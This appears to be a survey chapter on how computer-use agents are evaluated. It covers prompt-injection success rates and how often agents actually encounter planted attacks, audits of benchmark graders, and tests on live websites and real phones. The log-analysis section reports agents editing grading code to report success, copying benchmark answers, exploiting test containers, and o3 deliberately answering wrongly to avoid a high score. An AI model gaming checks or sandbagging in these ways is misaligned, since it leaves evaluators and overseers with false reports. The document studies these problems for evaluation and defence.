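A single attack attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other models ran on public services that may have had them, so safeguards don't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because competitors had developed their attacks partly against that model.

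However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a fivefold difference between two agents under old attacks disappeared once the attacker could adapt. The gap between Claude and GPT models might persist against an adaptive attacker, but the benchmark's results can't show whether it would. The benchmark also combines screen-based scenarios with others, so a model's total doesn't measure how safely it operates a GUI.

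### Agents that never reach the attack

Most benchmarks plant the hostile content at a fixed place and record a run as safe if the agent doesn't do what the attacker wants, even if the agent never saw the content. For example, an agent that doesn't scroll down to the reviews can't follow an instruction planted in one. Whether the agent saw the hostile content is called exposure.

Suppose testers run two shopping agents 100 times each, with a hostile review on one product page. Agent A opens the page in 40 runs and obeys the review in 10. Agent B opens it in 90 runs and obeys in 12.

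| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that met the attack | 40 | 90 |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 10 | 12 |
| Success rate over all runs | 10% | 12% |
| Success rate when the agent met the attack | 25% | 13% |

Agent A looks slightly safer than Agent B overall, but the attack is nearly twice as likely to succeed when Agent A encounters it. Better navigation alone would expose Agent A to the attack more often, just as it would expose weak agents to other hazards they currently fail to reach. If Agent A found the page as often as Agent B does, the attack's overall success rate against it would rise to 22.5%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that an update had made the agent less secure.

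Jin and colleagues measured how often agents miss planted attacks. In one condition, a person with a background in security research did each task by hand and chose where to plant the attack. The Gemini agent missed it in 13.3% of tasks. An agent that used Gemini to plan the steps and a smaller model to locate the buttons missed it in 12.0%. GUI-Owl missed it most often, in 22.9%, because it was the weakest at navigation. When the location was instead chosen from another agent's route, the two Gemini agents missed the attack almost as often, in 12.0% and 10.8% of tasks.

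MobileProbe, Jin and colleagues' system, first lets an agent do the task undisturbed and records its route. It then picks a page on that route where outsiders can post content and the agent is about to make an important decision. This reduced misses to between 3.6% and 6.0% for all three agents. Some remained because an agent doesn't always take the same route twice.

Missed attacks can distort a ranking of agents, as a rough calculation shows. When attacks were placed on the agents' own routes, Gemini and GUI-Owl gave in equally often, in 85.1% of tasks. Among the tasks in which each agent met the content, the rates were about 89% and 91%. If those rates also held at the places chosen by hand, the measured attack success rates would be about 78% for Gemini and 70% for GUI-Owl, so GUI-Owl would look eight points safer because it got lost more often and missed the attacks.

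Anthropic has dealt with exposure in two other ways. For Opus 4.6, it counted only the browser attacks that the model had viewed. For Opus 5, it selected environments in which the model always sees the attack. Both methods fairly compare how models respond to attacks they see, but leave out differences in how often models see them, which can matter to users. An agent that orders from the manufacturer's page and doesn't need to read reviews has low exposure for a good reason, and it will probably keep that advantage after an update. Testers can report the exposure rate alongside the success rate and note why the agent missed the attack, which would distinguish such an agent from one that got lost.

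### Lower bounds and real encounters

An agent that withstands an attack in a test may still have weaknesses that a different attacker, or the same one with more attempts, could find. Attack success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve under the same conditions, as Opus 4.6's jump from 0% to 78.6% demonstrates. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack several earlier models in a live bug bounty, which can reveal methods its automated attackers would miss. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the system card came out.

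Anthropic argues that its figures probably overstate the rates users face. Its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. In the GUI test of Opus 4.6, the scenarios were also simple, and the agent could always find the planted content. The rates can still be lower bounds for the best attack someone could devise, even if they are too high for an average encounter with a hostile page.

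The argument about repeated attempts is weaker for public pages, though, because one planted text can reach every agent that reads the page, as Anthropic also points out. If a planted review works on one agent in 200 and 10,000 agents read it, 50 users lose their data.

The number of users an attack harms depends on how often tasks involve a page with hostile content, how often the agent then sees that content, and how often it obeys. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks, one in 5,000 involves such a page, the agent sees the content half the time, and it obeys in 3.7% of those cases. About four tasks end in a successful attack. If one task in 50 involves such a page, the number is 370. Attack tests estimate how often the agent obeys, and tests like MobileProbe also check whether it sees the content in the tester's own tasks. Neither kind of test measures how common hostile pages are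 in real use, because the testers supply the pages themselves.

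## Audits of benchmark scores

A benchmark score can be wrong because of a fault in the task, the environment, the record of the run or the grader. An agent may order the right dishwasher pump and still fail because the grader checked for a different product link or the test shopping site was offline. Another agent may pass without doing the task. Some researchers have therefore regraded old trajectories.

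### Recorded failures that were wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that others had published and that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks. All the web runs came from a collection that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had assembled to test graders.

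GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read every trajectory, screenshots included, and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared answer was kept.

The recorded verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4–22.0%). In 16 of them (10.7% of all runs), the grader rejected a valid solution. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In five more runs, there was too little evidence to tell whether the verdict was correct.

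| Benchmark | What its grader checks | Runs | Valid solution rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
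| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate but need different repairs. WebArena's grader compared text too strictly and rejected, for instance, a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench's agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. WorkArena probably had the lowest error rate because a database record leaves little room for interpretation. The samples are small, so five errors in 23 runs are compatible with a true error rate of 10% to 42%, and no errors in 24 runs with a rate of up to 12%.

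The overall figure also depends on the judge. On the 104 runs that every judge reviewed, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight rejected solutions instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

### Why the agents really failed

The remaining 122 runs were genuine failures. Dong and colleagues assigned each one to the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

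| Stage | Runs | Share | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Going round in circles without finding a new plan (20), breaking the task's terms (18), relying on features that don't exist (5) |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9% | Clicking the wrong thing (9), misusing a tool (6), forgetting earlier information (2) |
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), checking badly or not at all (4) |
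| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% | |

One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Inaccurate clicking was the first mistake in only nine of the 122 failures, but a developer who knew only the success rate might have worked on click accuracy.

The shares are rough because causes are harder to judge than verdicts. Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between the two models was 0.71 on verdicts and 0.41 on causes. For example, an agent that repeats itself may have run out of plans, or it may have a good plan but not detect that its click did nothing. The web runs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models of the same period, so today's agents may fail for different reasons.

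### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, so that the benchmark records 40 failures. If Dong and colleagues' rates hold, about 4.3 of those failures were really successes (10.7% of 40), and about 1.9 came from broken tasks (4.7% of 40), which should not count at all. The corrected score is

(60 + 4.3) / (100 − 1.9) = 65.5%

The rates will not hold for every agent, however, because broken tasks make up a larger share of a stronger agent's failures, which makes each recorded failure less informative. If five of the 100 tasks are broken, they account for an eighth of the failures of an agent that fails 40 tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails only ten.

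Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so applying their rates can only raise a score. If the grader had also wrongly passed six of the 60 recorded successes, the corrected score would be 59.4%, slightly below the original.

Graders sometimes pass failed runs. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 web runs and found that the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' rule-based graders. At that rate, nearly ten of the 60 successes would be false, and removing them would lower the score to 55.6%. But the same graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Overall, they passed about two-thirds as many runs as the experts did, so the scores on those benchmarks were too low despite the wrong passes.

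Model graders can be too lenient. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) introduced a stricter grader, the Universal Verifier, which looks for the screenshots most relevant to each requirement of a task. They used it to re-grade runs from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. WebVoyager's own model grader had passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small agent, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent running GPT-5, the pass rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0%.

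The Universal Verifier makes mistakes too. On 106 Fara-7B runs from another benchmark, it passed 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures and failed 31% of those they had marked as successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use such rates to correct a score in both directions. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the share of real successes that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of real failures that it fails. The share of runs it passes is then

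p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.69 and q₀ = 0.92, the formula raises Fara-7B's score from 37.9% to 49%. That is still far below the 74.6% from the benchmark's own grader, so the original score was probably much too high. But the same formula raises GPT-5's score from 71.0% to 103%, which is impossible. The grader's error rates on a small agent's runs evidently don't apply to a stronger agent on different tasks, and some of the apparent inflation in GPT-5's score may be due to the new grader's strictness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates between models without justification, and adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

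### What the logs reveal

A corrected success rate still doesn't show how the agent succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators also have to read the trajectories. They read hundreds of published logs, sorted the problems they found into categories, and compared these with reports from evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the cases involve agents that write code or call tools, and the collection identifies possible problems without measuring how often they occur.

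In some cases, shortcuts had inflated the score. Web agents found a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and copied them. Some coding agents looked in later versions of a project to find the fix for a bug, and others changed the grading code so that it reported success. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, because the graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could alter. A GUI agent with a browser and a terminal has similar opportunities.

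In other cases, faults lowered the score. Strict limits on numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result on one benchmark by 17%, and a scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's on another by 16%. Some benchmarks counted a refusal as an inability to do the task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too high a score would count against it.

The third group is unsafe conduct that a good score can hide. Customer service agents refunded or charged people more than twice the correct amount. Evaluators can also read the logs to distinguish a typing error from the deletion of a whole project branch, although both score zero.

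They then tried the method on τ-Bench's simulated airline desk, using runs by 13 models, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of five successes in five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents had averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. This audit was also one-sided, because they started their search for faults from failed runs.

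GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for an exception to the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read agents' logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. Better checks, such as OSGuard's test for deleted browsing history, catch a lot. But the final state of a computer may look the same whether or not the agent copied the answer or opened a private file on the way, so claims about that kind of conduct have to be checked against the log.

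A more practical objection is that models will do most of the reading and will make errors. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that people had identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. But about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were wrong by the human standard. The models are therefore accurate enough to draw up a list for people to check, but not to remove tasks automatically.

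### Model graders and rare violations

Safety benchmarks such as OS-Harm depend on model graders, whose agreement with people varies. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, GPT-4o judged two agents on 250 desktop tasks each and agreed with human experts on 97.6% of one agent's runs and 96.4% of the other's. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which also tests computer-use agents, two people agreed on 210 of 216 runs, and the automated verdict matched theirs on 202 of those 210.

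Agreement was lower in two tests that didn't involve screens. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%) in *DailySafe* (2026). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents over four turns, GPT-5.4 agreed with individual human labels 78.1% of the time. But the human labelers agreed with each other on only 80.0% of the runs, so GPT-5.4 matched a person's label nearly as often as a second person would have.

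Much of this difference probably comes from how harm was defined. GPT-4o had a note for each desktop task stating which actions counted as harmful. The people and the model in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had to decide whether an agent had respected the limits of its authority, which leaves more room for disagreement.

Even 97% agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* they were common, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm on 73.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs. Suppose a grader catches 98% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, which is roughly how GPT-4o did there, and it marks 1,000 runs:

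| | Half the runs are unsafe | One run in 100 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 500 | 10 |
| Unsafe runs flagged | 490 | about 10 |
| Safe runs flagged by mistake | 15 | about 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 97% | 25% |

The grader has the same error rates in both columns. The second column has 990 safe runs and only ten violations, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by three to one. Counting flags would therefore give a violation rate of 4% instead of 1%. The formula above could correct this, but only if the tester knew the false-alarm rate very precisely. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 3% would reduce the estimated violation rate to zero.

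Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check web agents' runs for unwanted side effects. One version of this grader caught 71% of the side effects, but only 7% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a current one would presumably do better.

For rare harms, a model grader is more useful for choosing which runs people should read than for calculating a rate. In the second column, a person could find nearly all the violations by reading only 40 runs. To estimate how many the grader missed, they would also have to read a sample of the runs it did not flag.

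### Leaked and outdated tasks

A task is not a valid test if the agent already knows the answer, even if the grader is flawless. Benchmark questions and answers end up in training data, and an agent with web access may look them up during the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that realised they were taking a test called BrowseComp and searched for its specification. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend hiding random strings, called canary tokens, in places that an honest agent has no reason to visit. If one appears in an agent's output, the score is suspect.

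Tasks also go out of date. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, found that more than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks had fixed dates, such as a hotel booking for January 2024. Later testers moved the dates forward, often without saying by how much. This can change a task's difficulty, because an agent can need many more clicks in a calendar to reach a date eight months away than one next week. For about 15% of the tasks, such as naming the 100-metre world record, a model could often answer from memory or with a single search.

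Replacing old tasks with new ones helps with both problems but makes scores from different years harder to compare. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping one set of tasks stable for comparison and changing another.

### What a report should contain

A reader who wants to check a score needs to be able to repeat the test or re-mark the runs. Taken together, these audits suggest that an evaluation report should include:

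- the versions of the tasks, environment, grader, model and harness, the step limit and safeguards, and the date and country of the runs
- the trajectories of successes as well as failures, with screenshots, actions, tool responses and timestamps
- the instructions the grader received, the evidence it saw and its decision on each run
- the grader's error rates in both directions, the number of runs people checked to estimate them, and how often those people agreed with each other
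- the number of runs per task, with confidence intervals and a statement of whether anyone has corrected the score
- separate counts of failures, refusals and broken tasks.

Screenshots may not be enough to judge whether an agent did its task correctly. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent asked to record one video recorded three, and two other graders passed the run. The error showed up in the device's stored media, so testers should save the machine's final state as well as screenshots.

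Testers can also evaluate the grader before running any agent on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues check that it accepts a reference solution, rejects attempts that are incomplete or do nothing, and gives the same result three times in a row. They also delete one of the grader's checks to see whether it then grades any sample attempt incorrectly. If it doesn't, the samples can't show whether that check works.

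Companies may not want to publish full logs, which can expose private data and trade secrets and leak the tasks into future training data. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Even a small sample would help fill the gap that Dong and colleagues left. If an evaluator rechecked 50 randomly chosen successes and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all recorded successes were wrong.

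## Tests on live websites, real phones and released products

An agent that orders the right product on a copy of a shopping website may fail on the real site, which can require a login, show a CAPTCHA or block it as a bot. So researchers have also tested agents on live websites, physical phones and ordinary computers. Agents did far worse there on some kinds of task and very well on others.

### Early scores on live websites

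By early 2025, several companies had reported that their agents completed 80–90% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which runs on live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a study of how online shops treat agents, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) note that agents completed far fewer live tasks in later studies such as Xue's than earlier results had suggested.

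Poor grading was one reason for the inflated scores. According to Akkil and colleagues, Xue's team found that the best automatic graders for WebVoyager disagreed with people on 20–40% of runs, and that grading got less accurate as tasks got harder.

Akkil and colleagues found other reasons when they compared how companies had run the benchmark. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, dropped 55 of the 643 tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. People then rechecked only the runs that the automatic grader had not passed, which could only raise the score. Browser Use reported a score of 89%, but it would have been 81% if the dropped tasks had counted as failures. The company Skyvern made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task required five.

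In Emergence WebVoyager, a stricter version of the WebVoyager benchmark, the agent has to use a named site, the script sets dates relative to the day of the test, and two people judge each run. The judges agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, completed 68.6% of the 535 tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original benchmark. Harder tasks and stricter rules about what counts as success are likely causes of the difference. Sampling error can't explain it, because it is only about four points either way, and a move out of the sandbox can't either, because both tests used live sites.

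Operator's success rate also varied widely between sites. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com result is compatible with a true rate of 21% to 51%. Even the top of that range is well below Operator's average, so the average is a poor guide for someone who wants to use it to book a hotel.

### Everyday errands

Most earlier live benchmarks tested whether agents could find information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first did each task and identified the network request that would complete it, such as the one the "Place order" button sends. To avoid placing real orders, software in the browser recorded this request when an agent sent it and blocked it before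 it reached the site. In the human runs, the software caught every final request and never blocked ordinary browsing.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on ClawBench, with 33.3%, and 68 of the tasks were not completed by any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.8%. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, reports a score of 65.3% for the same model on WebArena, which uses copies of websites. Not all of this 55-point difference comes from the move to live websites, because the two teams used different harnesses and every ClawBench task ends in a submission, often of a long form that the agent has to fill in from the user's documents.

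With six of the eight models, the agent often reached the final confirmation page but did not submit. ClawBench generally counts this as a failure, but Google's auto browse, for example, is designed to stop there and ask the user. The models failed in other ways too. GPT-5.4 quit early in 85 of its 153 runs. Sonnet 4.6 tended to keep going too long, with a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Some failed runs consisted largely of repeated attempts to get past anti-bot checks.

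Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded all the runs, including its own. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For Sonnet's runs, they agreed on 47 successes. For GPT-5.4's, the grader passed ten runs and the reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they agreed on no successes. The 85.0% agreement came entirely from runs they both marked as failures. GPT-5.4's success rate was below 10% by either count, but we don't know which tasks it completed.

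### Released browser agents

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested five products that were publicly available in late 2025: Manus, Genspark, Fellou, Comet and Dia. The tasks involve research across several live sites. In one, the agent has to choose a laptop by comparing specifications, stock, customer reviews and videos. Each task requires the agent to perform about seven complex actions, such as dragging a map, and to read visual content about four times, such as taking a value from a chart.

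Manus had the highest success rate among the agents, at 8.0%, but computer science graduate students given an hour per task reached only 10.0%. A run succeeds only if it passes every check, and Xu and colleagues say that people usually failed by missing one constraint in a long task. That seems inconsistent with their finding that people passed only 35% of the checks on complex actions, since someone who misses one constraint should pass most of the checks.

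The grader may be part of the explanation. It reads the final answer and the pages it cites, so it can fail a person who did the work but didn't write it up. Comet and the human group wrote by far the longest answers and earned the most partial credit (48% and 35%). CAP's success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these products would satisfy a user.

The ranking is also uncertain, because about two tasks out of 198 separate Manus from second-placed Fellou (7.0%). Some of the researchers worked at FellouAI, which makes Fellou.

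### Sites that refuse agents

An agent can fail a live test because of the site. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested 555 merchants' sites with two automated visitors that identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither could read the home page. The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. An agent working inside a person's ordinary browser may be able to read the home page more often, so these figures don't apply directly to products such as Claude in Chrome.

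Some sites are open to agents but leave out information they need. One resort's page included a mandatory charge in the nightly rate but did not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay was affordable. In a wider check of 330 merchants with online stores, automated visitors could determine the full price at only 18. An agent with $40 to spend on a dishwasher pump might have to reach the checkout page to find out whether that is enough.

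Benchmarks treat blocked runs differently, and this alone can change a score considerably. If an agent completes 60 of 100 runs, fails 20 through its own mistakes and is blocked by the site in the other 20, its success rate is 60% when blocked runs count as failures and 75% when they are excluded.

| Rule | Used in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count a block as a failure | ClawBench, in most cases | 60% |
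| Leave blocked runs out | MobileWorld-Real, a phone benchmark | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Let a person solve the CAPTCHA, then continue | Emergence WebVoyager | 75%, if the agent does as well in these runs as in the others |

The 60% figure is what a user should expect when running the agent unattended, while a developer who wants to know how often the agent itself goes wrong should use the 75% figure. CAP avoids having to choose between two such figures by excluding sites that block automated access or require a login, which made up 31 of its 139 candidates. Login walls therefore can't be the main reason for its low scores.

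### Real phones

The Alibaba team built MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 everyday tasks in 104 apps. It runs on physical Android phones with real accounts, mostly in Chinese apps. The team also used AndroidDaily (Sui and colleagues, 2026), which has common tasks on real phones, and MobileWorld, which runs on simulated phones. The table gives success rates for the same models on all three.

| Model | MobileWorld (simulated) | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily (real) |
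|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |

All the models except GUI-Owl did better in both tests on real phones than on the simulated phones of MobileWorld. MobileWorld concentrates on long tasks that span several apps, so the gap doesn't mean that real phones are easier. The results do show that strong models can now do most common phone tasks on real devices. The same Gemini model completed 93.8% of AndroidDaily's tasks and 9.8% of ClawBench's errands, so the kind of task, the harness and the scoring rules can matter more than whether the setting is real.

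Simulated scores also don't reliably predict which model will do better on a real phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about five fewer of MobileWorld's 117 tasks than Qwen 3.7 Plus, but scored 13.5 points higher on MobileWorld-Real.

To find out what goes wrong on real phones, the Alibaba team reviewed every failed run by Qwen 3.7 Plus. It attributed 52.0% of the failures to conditions that simulators rarely reproduce:

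- In 24.7%, the model misread the page. For example, it took the grey hint in an empty search box for real text and kept trying to delete it.
- In 18.2%, adverts, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages got in the way.
- In 9.1%, it could not control a scroll wheel, slider or date picker, and swiped past the right value in both directions.

Most of the others involved getting lost in an app's menus, repeating an action that had no effect, or forgetting which parts of the task were done.

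The high scores on MobileWorld-Real depend partly on the test's rules. The team excludes runs spoiled by the environment and lets the agent ask a stand-in for the user to supply missing information or take over at a CAPTCHA. A panel of five model graders decides each result by majority vote. The panel agreed with experts on 92.8% of 666 runs, and the remaining 7.2% is larger than the 3.5-point gap between first and second place.

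Qwen-UI-Agent had another advantage because Alibaba trained it on the company's own fleet of real phones. The team kept the test tasks out of the training data, but training may still have covered many of the apps used in the test.

### The user's own computer

A sandbox desktop starts with the right files in place and nobody else using it. On a person's own computer, the agent may find several files with similar names, an expired session or a window covering the one it needs. The user may also move the mouse or change the request halfway through. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harness for these conditions. Where an app allows it, the agent presses buttons through the labels meant for screen readers, without moving the user's pointer. It is supposed to check with the user before taking over the mouse.

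The team, also at Alibaba, tried the harness on Macs with four tasks: solving a workbook of puzzles, filling in a visa form, researching snacks for someone with dietary restrictions, and comparing two Paris hotels. The table shows the results alongside how often the same models fully completed the offline tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*, which the team ran with a related harness.

| Model | Offline *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks completed | Mac tasks completed | Estimated cost per Mac task |
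|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.3% | 4 of 4 | $18.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6% | 3 of 4 | $17.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.7% | 2 of 4 | $0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.9% | 3 of 4 | $1.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 27.6% | 2 of 4 | $0.12 |

The Mac results count one run per task. With four successes in four runs, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence, and the tasks differ from those in the sandbox. We therefore can't tell from these trials whether a real machine makes the work harder.

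These tests are more useful for showing how an agent can go wrong in real use. In an earlier shopping run, Qwen3.8-Max was working on an Amazon page in the background when it requested a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed a login page for Taobao, another shop, which was in front. GPT-6 Astra requested a screenshot of the Amazon page instead. A full-desktop screenshot can also expose private messages unrelated to the task.

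The best agents no longer seem to have trouble with short office tasks just because they run in the real product. They score 98% on Artificial Analysis tasks that run in Microsoft's live web apps, though each task starts from a prepared file and involves no third-party websites.

### The actions that live tests avoid

Live tests mostly leave out the actions that matter most for trust, such as spending money and writing to strangers. CAP includes no purchases or emails. Zhou and colleagues allowed no purchases or reservations in their Mac trials. MobileWorld-Real includes some posting and sharing but excludes tasks that depend on a particular bank card, shopping basket or past order.

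ClawBench comes closest to a real purchase, but it blocks the final request, so the shop never sends a confirmation page. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would notice a wrong total on that page, order the item again because the page was slow to load, or tell the user honestly what it had bought. ClawBench also leaves out tasks with several irreversible steps because it can block only one.

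The block doesn't make the rest of the run safe, either. If an agent posted the user's address in the shop's public question box before checkout, the post would go through, because the software blocks only the order. Zhang and colleagues state this limit and guarantee safety only for the request they marked in each task.

Live tests are also impossible to repeat exactly, because sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and vary by country. *TIMEWARP*, by Ishmam and Marino (2026), recreates six generations of web design in a sandbox to study design changes under controlled conditions. It found that agents relying on screenshots were especially vulnerable to these changes.

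Cost also makes repeated runs difficult. One pass through ClawBench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $1,150 in model fees, or $7.51 per task. Zhang and colleagues say such costs limited how many repeated trials they could report, so their scores don't show how consistent the agents are.

Very little of this work measures trustworthiness. Emergence WebVoyager, ClawBench, CAP, MobileWorld-Real, AndroidDaily and the Mac trials all use task success as their main score. An agent that scores 97.5% on AndroidDaily may still have leaked private data or obeyed a stranger's instructions in the runs it passed.

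ClawBench comes closest to measuring trustworthiness, because its grader compares the details in the blocked request with those a person entered. This comparison could reveal a wrong delivery address or an unwanted protection plan. ClawBench also records the network traffic from each run, so a tester could check whether the user's address appears in any request that left the browser, including any sent to the question box.

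## Records of agents in everyday use

Live tests mostly avoid spending money or writing to strangers, but customers' agents do both. Outsiders learn about those agents' behavior from companies' usage data, reports of individual failures, and studies of people supervising an agent.

### What people hand over, and how closely they watch

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people used Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the search company Perplexity, between July and October 2025. Five of the paper's six authors work at Perplexity. Of the requests from 100,000 randomly chosen agent users, 36% concerned productivity, 21% learning, 16% media and 10% shopping. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises, which shopping and office benchmarks leave out.

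They also recorded where the agent worked. Five websites accounted for 97% of the requests about music, but the top five for account management, such as logging in and changing settings, accounted for only 28%. A test on a handful of sites would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent manages accounts, especially since an agent's success can vary between sites as much as Operator's did.

The people in the data were not typical either. Those who got Comet on its first day made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as those who joined when it opened to everyone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that such studies focus on US-based platforms. The Comet study examined who uses the agent, how much and for what, so a buyer can't learn from it how often the agent went wrong.

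More is known about supervision, though mostly of agents that write code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets. One consists of whole sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading it.

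People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. And while programmers can test code before releasing it, someone watching a GUI agent can't test an email before the agent sends it.

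Of the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic considers an upper bound. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be higher. If an agent takes 30 steps to order a dishwasher pump and only the last one spends the user's money, about 3% of its actions are hard to reverse, but every order includes one. Nearly half of the tool calls were also for software engineering, where long runs of file edits push the percentage down.

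Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests. It had no way to check whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

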